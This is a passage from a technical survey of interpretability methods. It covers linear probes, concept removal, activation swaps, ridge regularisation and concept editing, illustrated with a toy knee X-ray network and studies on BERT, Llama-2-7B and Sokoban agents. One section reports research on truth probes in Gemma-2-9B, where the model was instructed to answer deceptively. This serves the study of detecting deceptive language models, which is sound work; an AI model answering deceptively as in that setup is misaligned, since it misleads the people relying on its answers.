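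Fitting within one class applies the same idea. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends drawing all the examples from one class, so that the vector does not pick up the features that distinguish the classes, and says the difference of means needs this precaution too. Kumar and colleagues likewise hold the other label fixed to obtain a clean probe. This restriction leaves fewer examples to fit on. Of the 100 knees without spurs in the toy dataset, only 20 have narrowed joints. Other features that vary within the class can still stand in for the concept.

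Using the same weights at every position improved most of the alignment measures in tests by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, but it would be the wrong choice for a concept that depends on position, such as which of a truck's blinkers is on.

Making vectors perpendicular is riskier. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, started from vectors for "beard" and "necktie" that pointed in similar directions, because both appear mostly in photographs of men. They added a penalty for overlap, weighted by a number $\alpha$:

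$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{CAV}}$ measures how well the vectors fit their concepts, each row of $C$ is one vector, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The vectors became almost perpendicular and still separated their concepts nearly as well as before. This is encouraging if the network encodes both concepts, but in the toy network the only direction perpendicular to "narrowed" is the one that distinguishes left knees from right knees, so a strong penalty would turn the "bone spur" vector into a "left knee" vector. Erogullari and colleagues warn that too large an $\alpha$ produces arbitrary directions, and they monitor how well the vectors detect their concepts.

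Paired examples are the most general remedy, because the analyst does not need to know what the stand-in feature is. If $x$ is an X-ray without a spur and $x'$ is the same X-ray with one, then $h(x') - h(x)$ contains only the effect of the spur. In the toy network, this difference is zero for every pair. *CEBaB* (2022) provides counterfactual versions of texts for such comparisons. For images, *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) used generative models to add or remove a concept, and recovered at least part of its true effect on the classifier. But a generative model trained on the same correlated data might also narrow the joint when it adds a spur, and the pair would then reproduce the original error.

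## Testing whether the network uses a concept it seems to encode

Researchers test whether a network's output depends on a concept by altering the activations and seeing how the output changes. They either remove the concept's direction from the activations or replace the value along that direction with the value from another input.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Let $v$ be a probe's direction, scaled to length one. Subtracting the part of the activations that lies along $v$ gives

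$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The probe now gives every input the same score, because $v \cdot h' = 0$. The rest of the network computes its output from $h'$, so its performance should fall if it relied on the removed part.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a repeated version of this test on BERT. They fitted a probe for a grammatical property, removed its directions, fitted a new probe to what was left, and continued until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

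Removing hundreds of directions will damage almost any network, so one control removed the same number of random directions for comparison. A second control gave the damaged model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its last step. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions | Labels given back |
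|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

Word accuracy was about 94% before any removal, since BERT's input included the word it had to predict. The results for parts of speech are good evidence that BERT uses them. Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower accuracy.

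The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. Removing them took out 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, accuracy was 4.7% after either kind of removal. Hiding the word also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Removing them then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so BERT may use phrase boundaries slightly.

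Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe predicted a property and how much removing that property hurt the model's performance. However, they tested only six properties, which is too few to rule out a correlation.

A removal test can still wrongly suggest that a network uses a concept when the removed direction encodes a stand-in feature. In the toy knee network, the output is $3h_1$, where $h_1$ encodes narrowing, and the misleading "bone spur" vector is $(1, 0)$. Removing that direction makes the output zero for every knee, as if the network had relied on spurs. If the spur labels are then given back and the last step is retrained with only those labels as input, it can predict narrowing correctly for 80% of knees, whereas the original network was correct for all of them. The removal must therefore have taken out more than the spur information.

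### Why removing one direction settles little

Many researchers test whether a network needs a concept by removing only a single direction. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that this test doesn't work because the concept usually survives. Suppose a layer stores the concept $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can read $y$ perfectly. The layer still contains the concept, but performance collapses if the later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second.

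Jiang tested this on small networks that had to track a known quantity, such as whether a string so far contained an odd number of ones. When Jiang removed one direction and refitted the probe, it came within 0.02 of its original accuracy in 58 of 60 networks. On a task about nested brackets, removing the direction could still reduce a network's accuracy by close to a third. On the other two tasks, it lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, which might suggest that those networks hardly used the quantity.

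Repeated removal reversed that impression. Jiang removed up to 100 of the 128 directions in a layer, stopping early if the probes' accuracy fell to chance. In nine of the ten combinations of network design and task, the networks lost 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance. When Jiang removed the same number of random directions, they lost at most 4%. The networks clearly relied on the removed directions, but their losses do not measure the effect of deleting the concept entirely, because the erasure was often incomplete. In one design, probes could still recover the odd-or-even answer with 86% accuracy.

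In one network, by contrast, removing 23 directions left a new probe only 51% accurate at telling odd from even, yet the network did the task as well as before. It evidently did not need a linear encoding at that layer.

Jiang rightly concludes that neither a large nor a negligible drop in performance after removing one direction shows whether a network needs a concept, but a large drop that random directions do not reproduce is still evidence that the network uses it. In the two-copy example, performance collapses only if the network was using the first copy. A negligible drop is much less informative, because the network may use the other copy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar case, in which the truth of a statement could still be fully decoded after one direction was removed, and calls the result "uninterpretable rather than negative". Refitting the probe on the edited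 activations can detect this problem with little computation.

Removing a concept can also produce activations unlike those of any real input. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compares removal with switching a concept to its other value. The researchers edited BERT's encoding of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. Removal scored 0.33 and switching 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully an edit achieved its aim, although both used the same classifiers. Switching disturbed the encoding of a nearby noun only slightly more than removal did.

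Canby and colleagues point out that "boy" can become "boys", but no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The checking probes had therefore not been trained on anything like the activations produced by removing number, which may explain part of the low score.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

A swap avoids the need to define what an absent concept looks like. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, and gives the base the source's value along $v$:

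$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

Everything perpendicular to $v$ stays as it was in the base. Suppose the base is a person born in the 1920s and the source is a person born in the 1980s. If $v$ is the direction the network uses for birth year, the answer for the base person should move to the 1980s.

The choice of pairs determines whether a swap can expose a stand-in feature. If the knee with a spur has a narrow joint and the knee without a spur has a wide joint, swapping along the toy network's false "bone spur" vector changes the grade. If both knees have narrow joints, they have the same value of $h_1$, so the swap changes nothing. The analyst should therefore choose pairs that differ in the concept but not in its likely stand-ins.

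*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) had already provided good evidence that language models use a person's birth year. Heinzerling and Inui asked a version of Llama 2 when the philosopher Karl Popper was born, and it correctly answered 1902. They then pushed its activations by increasing amounts along directions that predicted birth years. Along one direction, the answer moved from 1880 at one extreme to 2012 at the other. Along other directions, the answer changed less smoothly, and a moderate push along one of them produced the year 1619.

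### Why an accurate probe can miss the direction the network uses

Because of this evidence, Emneby and colleagues could blame the direction if a swap for birth year failed. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts consisting of a name followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit was the decade. They took the 4,096 activations at the end of the name in the eighth layer, and compared three ways of finding a direction:

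- An unregularised probe, which fits the birth years by ordinary least squares.
- A ridge probe, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights. They tried a range of penalties and kept the one whose swaps worked best.
- Distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swaps along it produce the right answers, without trying to decode the year.

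The swap loss below is the average squared difference between the decade the model predicts after the swap and the source person's decade. Decoding loss is the squared error in predicting birth years, which are rescaled to a variance of 1.

| Direction in Llama-2-7B | Decoding loss | Swap loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the direction fitted to swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
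| Ridge probe | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Fitted to swaps | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

With no intervention at all, the swap loss is also 13.7, so swapping along the unregularised probe's direction achieved nothing.

To explain this failure, Emneby and colleagues describe the activations by their principal directions, which are perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently of one another, in the sense of being uncorrelated. The regression then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If $z_j$ is the coordinate of input $j$ along one such direction and $f_j$ is its birth year, both measured from their averages, the probe's weight $w$ minimises

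$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of inputs $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}(z, f)}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along the direction. Without a penalty, the probe divides the covariance by the variance alone, which can be tiny.

Even a direction that has nothing to do with birth year will have a small accidental covariance with it in any sample, typically about $\sigma \sigma_f / \sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the birth years. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ turns this into a weight of about

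$$\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma \sqrt{n}}$$

which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter.

Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and $\sigma_f = 1$. The network uses a direction that has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with birth year, and ignores another direction that has a standard deviation of 0.01. The ignored direction's accidental covariance is about $0.01/100 = 0.0001$.

| Direction | Weight with no penalty | Weight with $\lambda = 10{,}000$ |
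|---|---|---|
| Loud, used by the network | $1/4 = 0.25$ | $1/(4 + 1) = 0.2$ |
| Quiet, ignored by the network | $0.0001/0.0001 = 1$ | $0.0001/(0.0001 + 1) \approx 0.0001$ |

The quiet direction barely affects the unregularised probe's predictions, since its coordinate is usually about 0.01. But the probe gives it four times the weight of the loud direction, so the probe's direction points mostly along the quiet one. A swap along the probe's direction therefore moves the loud coordinate only $0.25^2/(0.25^2 + 1^2) \approx 6\%$ of the way to the source's value. When the probe is trained with the penalty, a swap moves the loud coordinate almost the whole way.

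Llama-2-7B has many directions that could cause this problem. For 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. Emneby and colleagues individually swapped the directions with the largest weights in the unregularised probe and found almost no effect. They also searched combinations of the 100 most heavily weighted directions and found none that changed the answer, although those 100 accounted for only about 35% of the probe's total squared weight.

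Their other test used a small transformer that predicts the next symbol from a random process with three hidden states. The ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state, so they could calculate exactly how the output should respond to an edit. They used each probe's weights to steer the activations towards chosen probabilities.

| Direction in the small transformer | Decoding loss | Intervention loss |
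|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Ridge probe | 0.00399 | 0.00195 |
| Fitted to interventions | 0.00321 | 0.00188 |

The data covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so sampling noise could not be the cause. One direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight. Such a small variance looks like rounding error, but Emneby and colleagues do not establish its origin.

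Testing a probe on new examples does not reliably reveal this failure. It did in Llama-2-7B, where the unregularised probe's decoding loss rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's loss barely changed. But in the small transformer, the unregularised probe decoded new sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe, even though it had almost no effect on the output.

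An analyst who tried only the unregularised probe would have wrongly concluded that Llama-2-7B does not use birth years. When an intervention fails, it makes sense to repeat the test with several regularisation penalties on the probe, and with a direction fitted to interventions if resources allow, before concluding that the model does not use the concept.

A very large penalty brings a probe for a yes-or-no concept close to the difference of means, but in Llama-2-7B, swaps became less effective again once the penalty was too large.

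The evidence for ridge probes comes from one language model and one small transformer. The formula applies to regression on numbers, but most probes are classifiers. Even the direction fitted to swaps removed only about half of the loss in Llama-2-7B. Heinzerling and Inui found that most of the information about such quantities occupies two to six dimensions, so a single direction may not capture enough of it.

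### When a successful swap misleads

A swap can also produce the right answer through a route that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

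A swap along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves the third unit unchanged. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which is what a perfect swap would give. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the edit carried it into the second unit, which is normally inactive.

They found a similar direction in GPT-2 on the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives a bottle of milk. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Removing the part of the direction that the next weights map to zero cut the reduction to 13.5%, and swapping all of the layer's hidden units slightly increased the preference for the right name.

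Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the swap changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They also show that removing the ignored part is an unreliable check, because in the copying network it would reduce the effect of swapping the third unit by 80%, even though that unit carries the number.

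Comparing the result with a swap of the whole layer avoids Wu and colleagues' second objection. If replacing all of the layer's values with the source's does not move the answer towards the source's, the layer probably does not pass on the concept in normal operation. Emneby and colleagues try to avoid unnatural activations by copying only values that the source has along $v$. The swap in the copying network also copies only such values, so this precaution is not sufficient.

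### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

A probe's direction can influence the output even if many of the features it reads do not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer deceptively and recorded whether it said "True" or "False".

A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 16,384 features. These were ranked once by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

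Next they subtracted groups of features from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. It is fairer to compare the 6% with the 13% than with the 27%, because removing more features naturally flips more answers. On statements they had not used to rank the features, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%.

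The paper's title slightly overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. The features most aligned with the probe had little effect partly because alignment does not measure how strongly a feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, without looking at the model's answers, removing them flipped 17.6% of the answers.

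The edits also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards saying "True" regardless of the facts.

They left out another truth probe, a logistic one, because the features it relied on changed with the strength of the regularisation penalty. Its training accuracy stayed at 98% or above at every penalty, but with a strong penalty its top 30 features hardly overlapped with those of the unregularised probe. Classification probes may therefore also need to be tested at several penalties.

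### What the two results allow one to infer

The table assumes that the analyst has scored the probe on new examples and compared each edit with random edits of the same size.

| Probe | Edit | What follows | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The output changes as the concept predicts | The output depends on something along this direction, either the concept or a stand-in feature | Swap between inputs that differ only in the concept, and compare with a swap of the whole layer |
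| Accurate | One direction has no effect | Very little: the probe may have missed the direction that the network uses, or there may be another copy | Try other penalties, then refit the probe and remove more directions |
| Accurate | No effect even after new probes fall to chance | The network does not need a linear encoding of the concept at this layer | Test other layers and non-linear encodings |
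| Accurate | The output changes no more than after random edits | No evidence of use | Use a smaller edit |
| Near chance | The output changes | The network uses something here, but perhaps not the concept in the form that the probe tested | Look for a related concept or a non-linear encoding |
| Near chance | No effect | No evidence that the network encodes or uses the concept here | Change only the concept in the input |

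These inferences apply only to the place in the network that was tested. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count up to ten shapes. The network processes the image in patches and makes its prediction from a separate summary vector. In the middle layers, probes could predict the count from the summary vector with more than 90% accuracy, but swapping that vector between an image with one shape and an image with two did not change the network's answer, whereas the same swap in the last layers did. Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers were still adding information from the patches to the summary vector, which would overwrite the effect of a swap there.

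The patches gave the opposite result. In the middle layers, probes could barely decode the count from a patch that contained a shape. Yet copying one such patch from the image with two shapes into the image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. With four shapes, copying up to three patches never restored the full count. The patches probably carry a cruder signal that helps the network count, and a probe for the exact number is a poor test of it.

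## Editing a concept that the network does not encode

A doctor may notice that what looks like a bone spur on an X-ray is an imaging artifact, and ask what grade the network would give without it. She cannot use a swap to find out, because she has no second X-ray to copy a value from. She has to choose the value herself and find activations that match it.

### What "no bone spur" should mean

A concept bottleneck model has a unit for the predicted spur that the doctor can overwrite, but an ordinary network does not. The natural standard for an edit is the grade that the network would give to the same X-ray without the spur. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, define a measure of this kind for networks that control robots. If $x'$ is the input with the concept really changed and $z'$ is the edited activations, the error of the edit is

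$$R = \text{average of } d\big(g(z'),\ g(h(x'))\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between outputs. If the network does not encode the concept, $h(x')$ equals $h(x)$ and the best edit is to change nothing.

### Finding the nearest activations that satisfy a probe

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a way to edit concepts in any trained network. It needs a small set of examples with concept labels and has three steps:

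1. Fit a probe $q$ that predicts the concepts from a layer's activations $z = h(x)$.
2. Search for activations $z'$ that are close to $z$ but for which the probe gives the values $c'$ that the user has chosen.
3. Run the remaining layers on $z'$ to get the new output, $g(z')$.

The second step minimises

$$\lambda\, L\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

where $L$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the chosen values, $d$ is usually the ordinary straight-line distance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match matters compared with staying close.

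For one concept and a linear probe $w \cdot z + b$, we can solve the strict version of this problem by hand. Suppose the reading must equal a target $t$ exactly. Moving perpendicular to $w$ adds distance without changing the reading, so the shortest route is straight along $w$. A step of $a\,w$ changes the reading by $a\,|w|^2$, which gives

$$z' = z + (t - w \cdot z - b)\,\frac{w}{|w|^2}$$

A user usually corrects only some of the concepts. Laguna and colleagues then set the others to the values the probe already predicts, which makes the search less likely to change them.

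The formula works for any $w$ that is not zero, whether or not the network encodes the concept.

### The edit applied to the toy network

In the toy network, $h_1$ is +1 for a narrowed joint and −1 otherwise, $h_2$ marks the side of the knee, and the score for "severe" is $3h_1$. The misleading "bone spur" vector is $(1, 0)$. Take a left knee with a spur and a narrowed joint, so that $z = (1, 1)$ and the probe reads +1. Asking for "no spur" means $t = -1$, and the formula gives

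$$z' = (1, 1) + (-1 - 1)\,(1, 0) = (-1, 1)$$

The score falls from 3 to −3. Erasing the spur from the picture instead would change neither the activations nor the score. The edit has removed the narrowing, not the spur. By Bhardwaj and colleagues' measure, the edit has an error of 6, while leaving the network unchanged has an error of 0.

A less accurate probe can make this worse, because the exact formula changes the activations more when the concept is less correlated with them. If the analyst fits the probe by least squares to labels of +1 and −1, its weight on $h_1$ is the correlation between spurs and narrowing, which is 0.6 in the toy dataset. To lower the probe's reading to −1, the formula has to move $h_1$ to $-1/0.6 \approx -1.67$, a value no X-ray produces, and the score falls to −5. With a correlation of 0.2, $h_1$ ends at −5 and the score at −15.

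The relaxed objective works better here because a weaker probe produces a smaller edit. If both of its terms are squared and $\lambda = 0.8$, $h_1$ ends at 0.40 when the correlation is 0.6 and at 0.81 when the correlation is 0.2.

Editing several concepts together can also expose the problem. An analyst with a second probe, for "narrowed", might ask for no spur while keeping the joint narrow. Both probes read $h_1$, so no activations satisfy both requests. With a large $\lambda$ and equal weights, the search settles near $h_1 = 0$, where both probes miss their targets by the same amount. These misses are a useful warning, but the analyst sees them only after labelling the stand-in feature.

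Canby and colleagues score edits on completeness (how fully the edit changes the intended property) and selectivity (how little it changes others). If the analyst checks the toy edit with the original probe, it looks perfectly complete. Canby and colleagues avoid this problem by training separate checking probes on data in which the two properties are independent. In the toy network, a checking probe for spurs would perform at chance even before the edit, and one for narrowing would show that the edit had reversed the narrowing.

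### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues call a network intervenable if its predictions improve when a user supplies correct concept values. They measure this as the average drop in prediction error:

$$\text{intervenability} = E\big[L_y(g(h(x)), y) - L_y(g(z'), y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct output, $L_y$ is the prediction error, and $z'$ is the result of an edit, usually one that sets some of the concepts to their true values. A positive number means the edits help.

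Intervenability measures how edits change accuracy, so it can be high for a concept that the network does not encode. Suppose radiologists graded knees by spurs alone, but the images were too coarse to show spurs. The toy network would rely on narrowing and get 80% of grades right. Inserting the true spur value along the vector $(1, 0)$ would set $h_1$ to match the spur and raise accuracy to 100%. Now suppose radiologists graded by narrowing alone. The same network would get every grade right, and the same edits would lower its accuracy to 80%. Intervenability would be positive in the first case and negative in the second, although the network and the probe are the same in both.

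In the first case, the edits would still help a doctor who only wants better grades, but she would not learn from them how the network processes an X-ray.

Laguna and colleagues warn that edits are likely to be spurious unless the activations correlate with the concept and the probe predicts it accurately. The warning is right, but a feature that only correlates with the concept can meet both conditions. They also point out that a good network need not be intervenable. Intervenability can be near zero because the concepts don't help to predict the output, so the network doesn't use them, or because the network already encodes them almost perfectly, so supplying their true values barely improves its predictions.

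### Corrections to bottleneck models

Edits can work very well when training has tied a unit to a concept. Koh and colleagues replaced the knee model's predicted concepts with the radiologists' values, starting with those whose correction had helped most on separate data. On a grading scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean squared error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Some of that gain is to be expected, since radiologists use these concepts to assign the grade.

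Another version used a weight of 0.01 for the concept labels during training, compared with 1 in the main model. It also had one unit per concept, but the units matched the concepts less closely. Inserting the true values slightly increased the error, so naming a unit "bone spur" is not enough to make overwriting it meaningful.

The later layers must also be able to handle the inserted values. Koh and colleagues trained the final part of one model on the radiologists' values instead of predicted ones. That model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concept values had been corrected. The final parts of the other models had received only predictions during training, and these are distributed differently from the true values.

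For reasons that remain unexplained, corrections were less effective with a linear final part than with a small non-linear network, although the two versions predicted the concepts and the grade about equally well before any corrections. Accuracy on concepts is therefore not a reliable guide to how well edits will work, even in a bottleneck model.

### Corrections to networks trained without concepts

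Laguna and colleagues tried the same kind of correction on networks trained without concept labels. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on these networks and whether edits improved the networks' predictions. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPR (the area under the precision-recall curve) also measures ranking, but guessing gives a value equal to the concept's frequency, so scores tend to be lower for rare concepts.

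| Data | Concepts | Probe AUROC | Probe AUPR | Did edits help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs | 85 | 0.991 | 0.979 | Yes |
| Small photographs of ten kinds of object | 143 | 0.713 | 0.802 | Yes |
| Artificial records | 30 | 0.716 | 0.710 | Yes |
| Chest X-rays | 13 | 0.743 | 0.170 | No |

The results for animals are less impressive than they look because the concept labels are assigned to whole species, as in the bird data, so supplying the true labels almost gives the network the answer. In one example, the network misclassifies a grizzly bear as an otter, and correcting attributes such as "fierce", "timid" and "walks" changes its answer to grizzly bear. The benefit of editing also depended on how Laguna and colleagues measured distance. When they used the angle between activation vectors instead of the straight-line distance, edits slightly lowered the network's AUROC on the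 same photographs.

The chest X-rays are closer to the doctor's situation. The network had to predict whether a radiologist's report contained any finding, and the concepts were items such as pneumonia, fracture and fluid around the lungs. Edits did not help the unmodified network on these X-rays or on a second collection. Yet probes on the unmodified network predicted the concepts almost as well as a bottleneck model did, with an AUROC of 0.743 against 0.744. This suggests that the edits failed because the network does not use the concepts, even though it encodes them. Laguna and colleagues likewise suggest that the network may not rely strongly on these concepts.

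The evidence for encoding is weaker than the matching AUROCs suggest, however. The bottleneck model had a clearly better AUPR, 0.224 against 0.170, so the two were not equally good at picking out concepts. A general sense of abnormality could also have helped the probes. The network distinguishes X-rays with and without findings with an AUROC of 0.789. If a pneumonia probe detected only abnormality, and half of the X-rays without pneumonia had no findings at all, its AUROC would be about

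$$0.5 \times 0.789 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.64$$

This assumes that the network scores pneumonia like any other finding.

But if the edits had moved such a general feature, they should have helped, because an X-ray with pneumonia has a finding by definition. Their failure suggests that the probes' directions had little influence on the output, as with the most accurate birth-year probe for Llama-2-7B, or that the edits were too weak. Repeating the chest X-ray edits with more strongly regularised probes and several values of $\lambda$ would help distinguish these explanations. Laguna and colleagues then retrained the later layers so that edits worked, but this changes the network instead of explaining it.

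### Edits that do nothing or cause damage

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. It pairs probes for clinical findings with a steering test. Experiments on other models show why such a test matters.

Bhardwaj and colleagues probed a robot-control model for task progress, the fraction of a task that remains. A linear probe on the first layer of its language model explained 95% of the variance. They then moved that layer's activations along the probe's direction, using nearly the same formula as above, to advance the probe's reading by a fifth of the task. The readings of probes on the 17 later layers did not change, and the robot did not switch to the actions it would need a fifth of the task later.

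The second result is weak evidence, because a fifth of the task later the arm and the objects would also have moved, and changing the progress reading alone could hardly give the robot their new positions. The first result is more informative, since it shows that the edit did not even change the progress readings from later layers. The probe may also have detected something narrower than progress. When the researchers changed the instruction from moving a pear to moving an apple, the probe's reading stayed almost the same, which suggests that it depended on the images and not on the task.

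An edit can also make a model less accurate. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a language model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from such failures on 1,273 questions, and none noticeably changed its accuracy. Erasing the direction associated with these failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect.

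Liu concludes that the direction is entangled with computation that the model needs, since most of it coincides with a general difference between correct and incorrect answers. The damage from erasing the direction fits this conclusion. But the probe did barely better than guessing, and the task was unusually hard for an edit because the model had to arrive at the right medical answer, which is more than changing one property, as in removing a spur.

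### Activations that no input would produce

Like the swap in the copying network, an edit along a probe's direction can change the output through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with four activations and two classes, A and B. One unit in the next layer computes

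$$\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4)$$

and this is 0 for every natural input of either class. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the class-B activations $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, for which the unit outputs 0.5. That alone changes the prediction to A, although no real member of class A activates this unit. The edit appears to confirm that the direction separates the classes, but it says nothing about how the network recognises class A.

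For a second class-B input in the example, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, the same edit changes the prediction through a unit that class A does use. One vector can therefore act through a normal route for one input and an abnormal one for another.

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of edit, including adding a difference of means, shift activations away from their natural distribution in real networks. Such a shift can be harmless, for instance when the next layer's weights map it to zero, but it can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of their example, the edited input is classified as A until a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, and then as a third class. Without the edit, no signal below 1 would produce that class. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far edited activations lie from natural ones and repeating the edit in different contexts.

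Laguna and colleagues' edits probably also moved activations outside their natural range. On their artificial data, most edited activations stayed among the originals at $\lambda = 0.2$, but many lay outside them at $\lambda = 0.4$. Their main experiments used $\lambda = 0.8$. Larger values improved predictions more, so tuning $\lambda$ for accuracy will tend to produce less natural activations.

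Non-linear probes involve a similar compromise. Laguna and colleagues found that edits through them improved predictions more than edits through linear probes. Canby and colleagues found that non-linear edits balanced completeness and selectivity better than linear edits in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers. In the last layer, however, non-linear edits scored at most 0.40 for selectivity at their most reliable settings, compared with 0.72 for a linear edit.

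### A network whose plans can be edited

The best reply to the claim that post-hoc methods do not permit interventions comes from a study of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a planning procedure from its designers or concept labels in its training.

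The agent's network keeps 32 activations for each square of the board in each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes on these activations to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if ever, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if ever. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board, so the network had computed something about the agent's future moves. During training, the probes' scores rose along with the number of additional levels the agent could solve when given extra time to think.

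Editing a plan meant adding a probe's weight vector for the desired answer to the activations of the relevant square. The experiment used 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The edits marked squares on the short route as "never" and pointed towards the long route at its start. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally choose. Random vectors of similar length served as a comparison.

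| Layer | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely, so some of the effect may come from just disturbing the short route. But the probes' vectors did much better in most cases. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan the probes read from the network also changed to the long route, and the agent followed it.

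*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of another Sokoban agent of the same design, explains why such edits can succeed. It found that particular activations at each square directly represent future moves in one direction. Resetting the stored values of all the plan-carrying activations lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points. Resetting a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3 points, while resetting the 37 activations that do not carry plans lowered it by 10.5 points.

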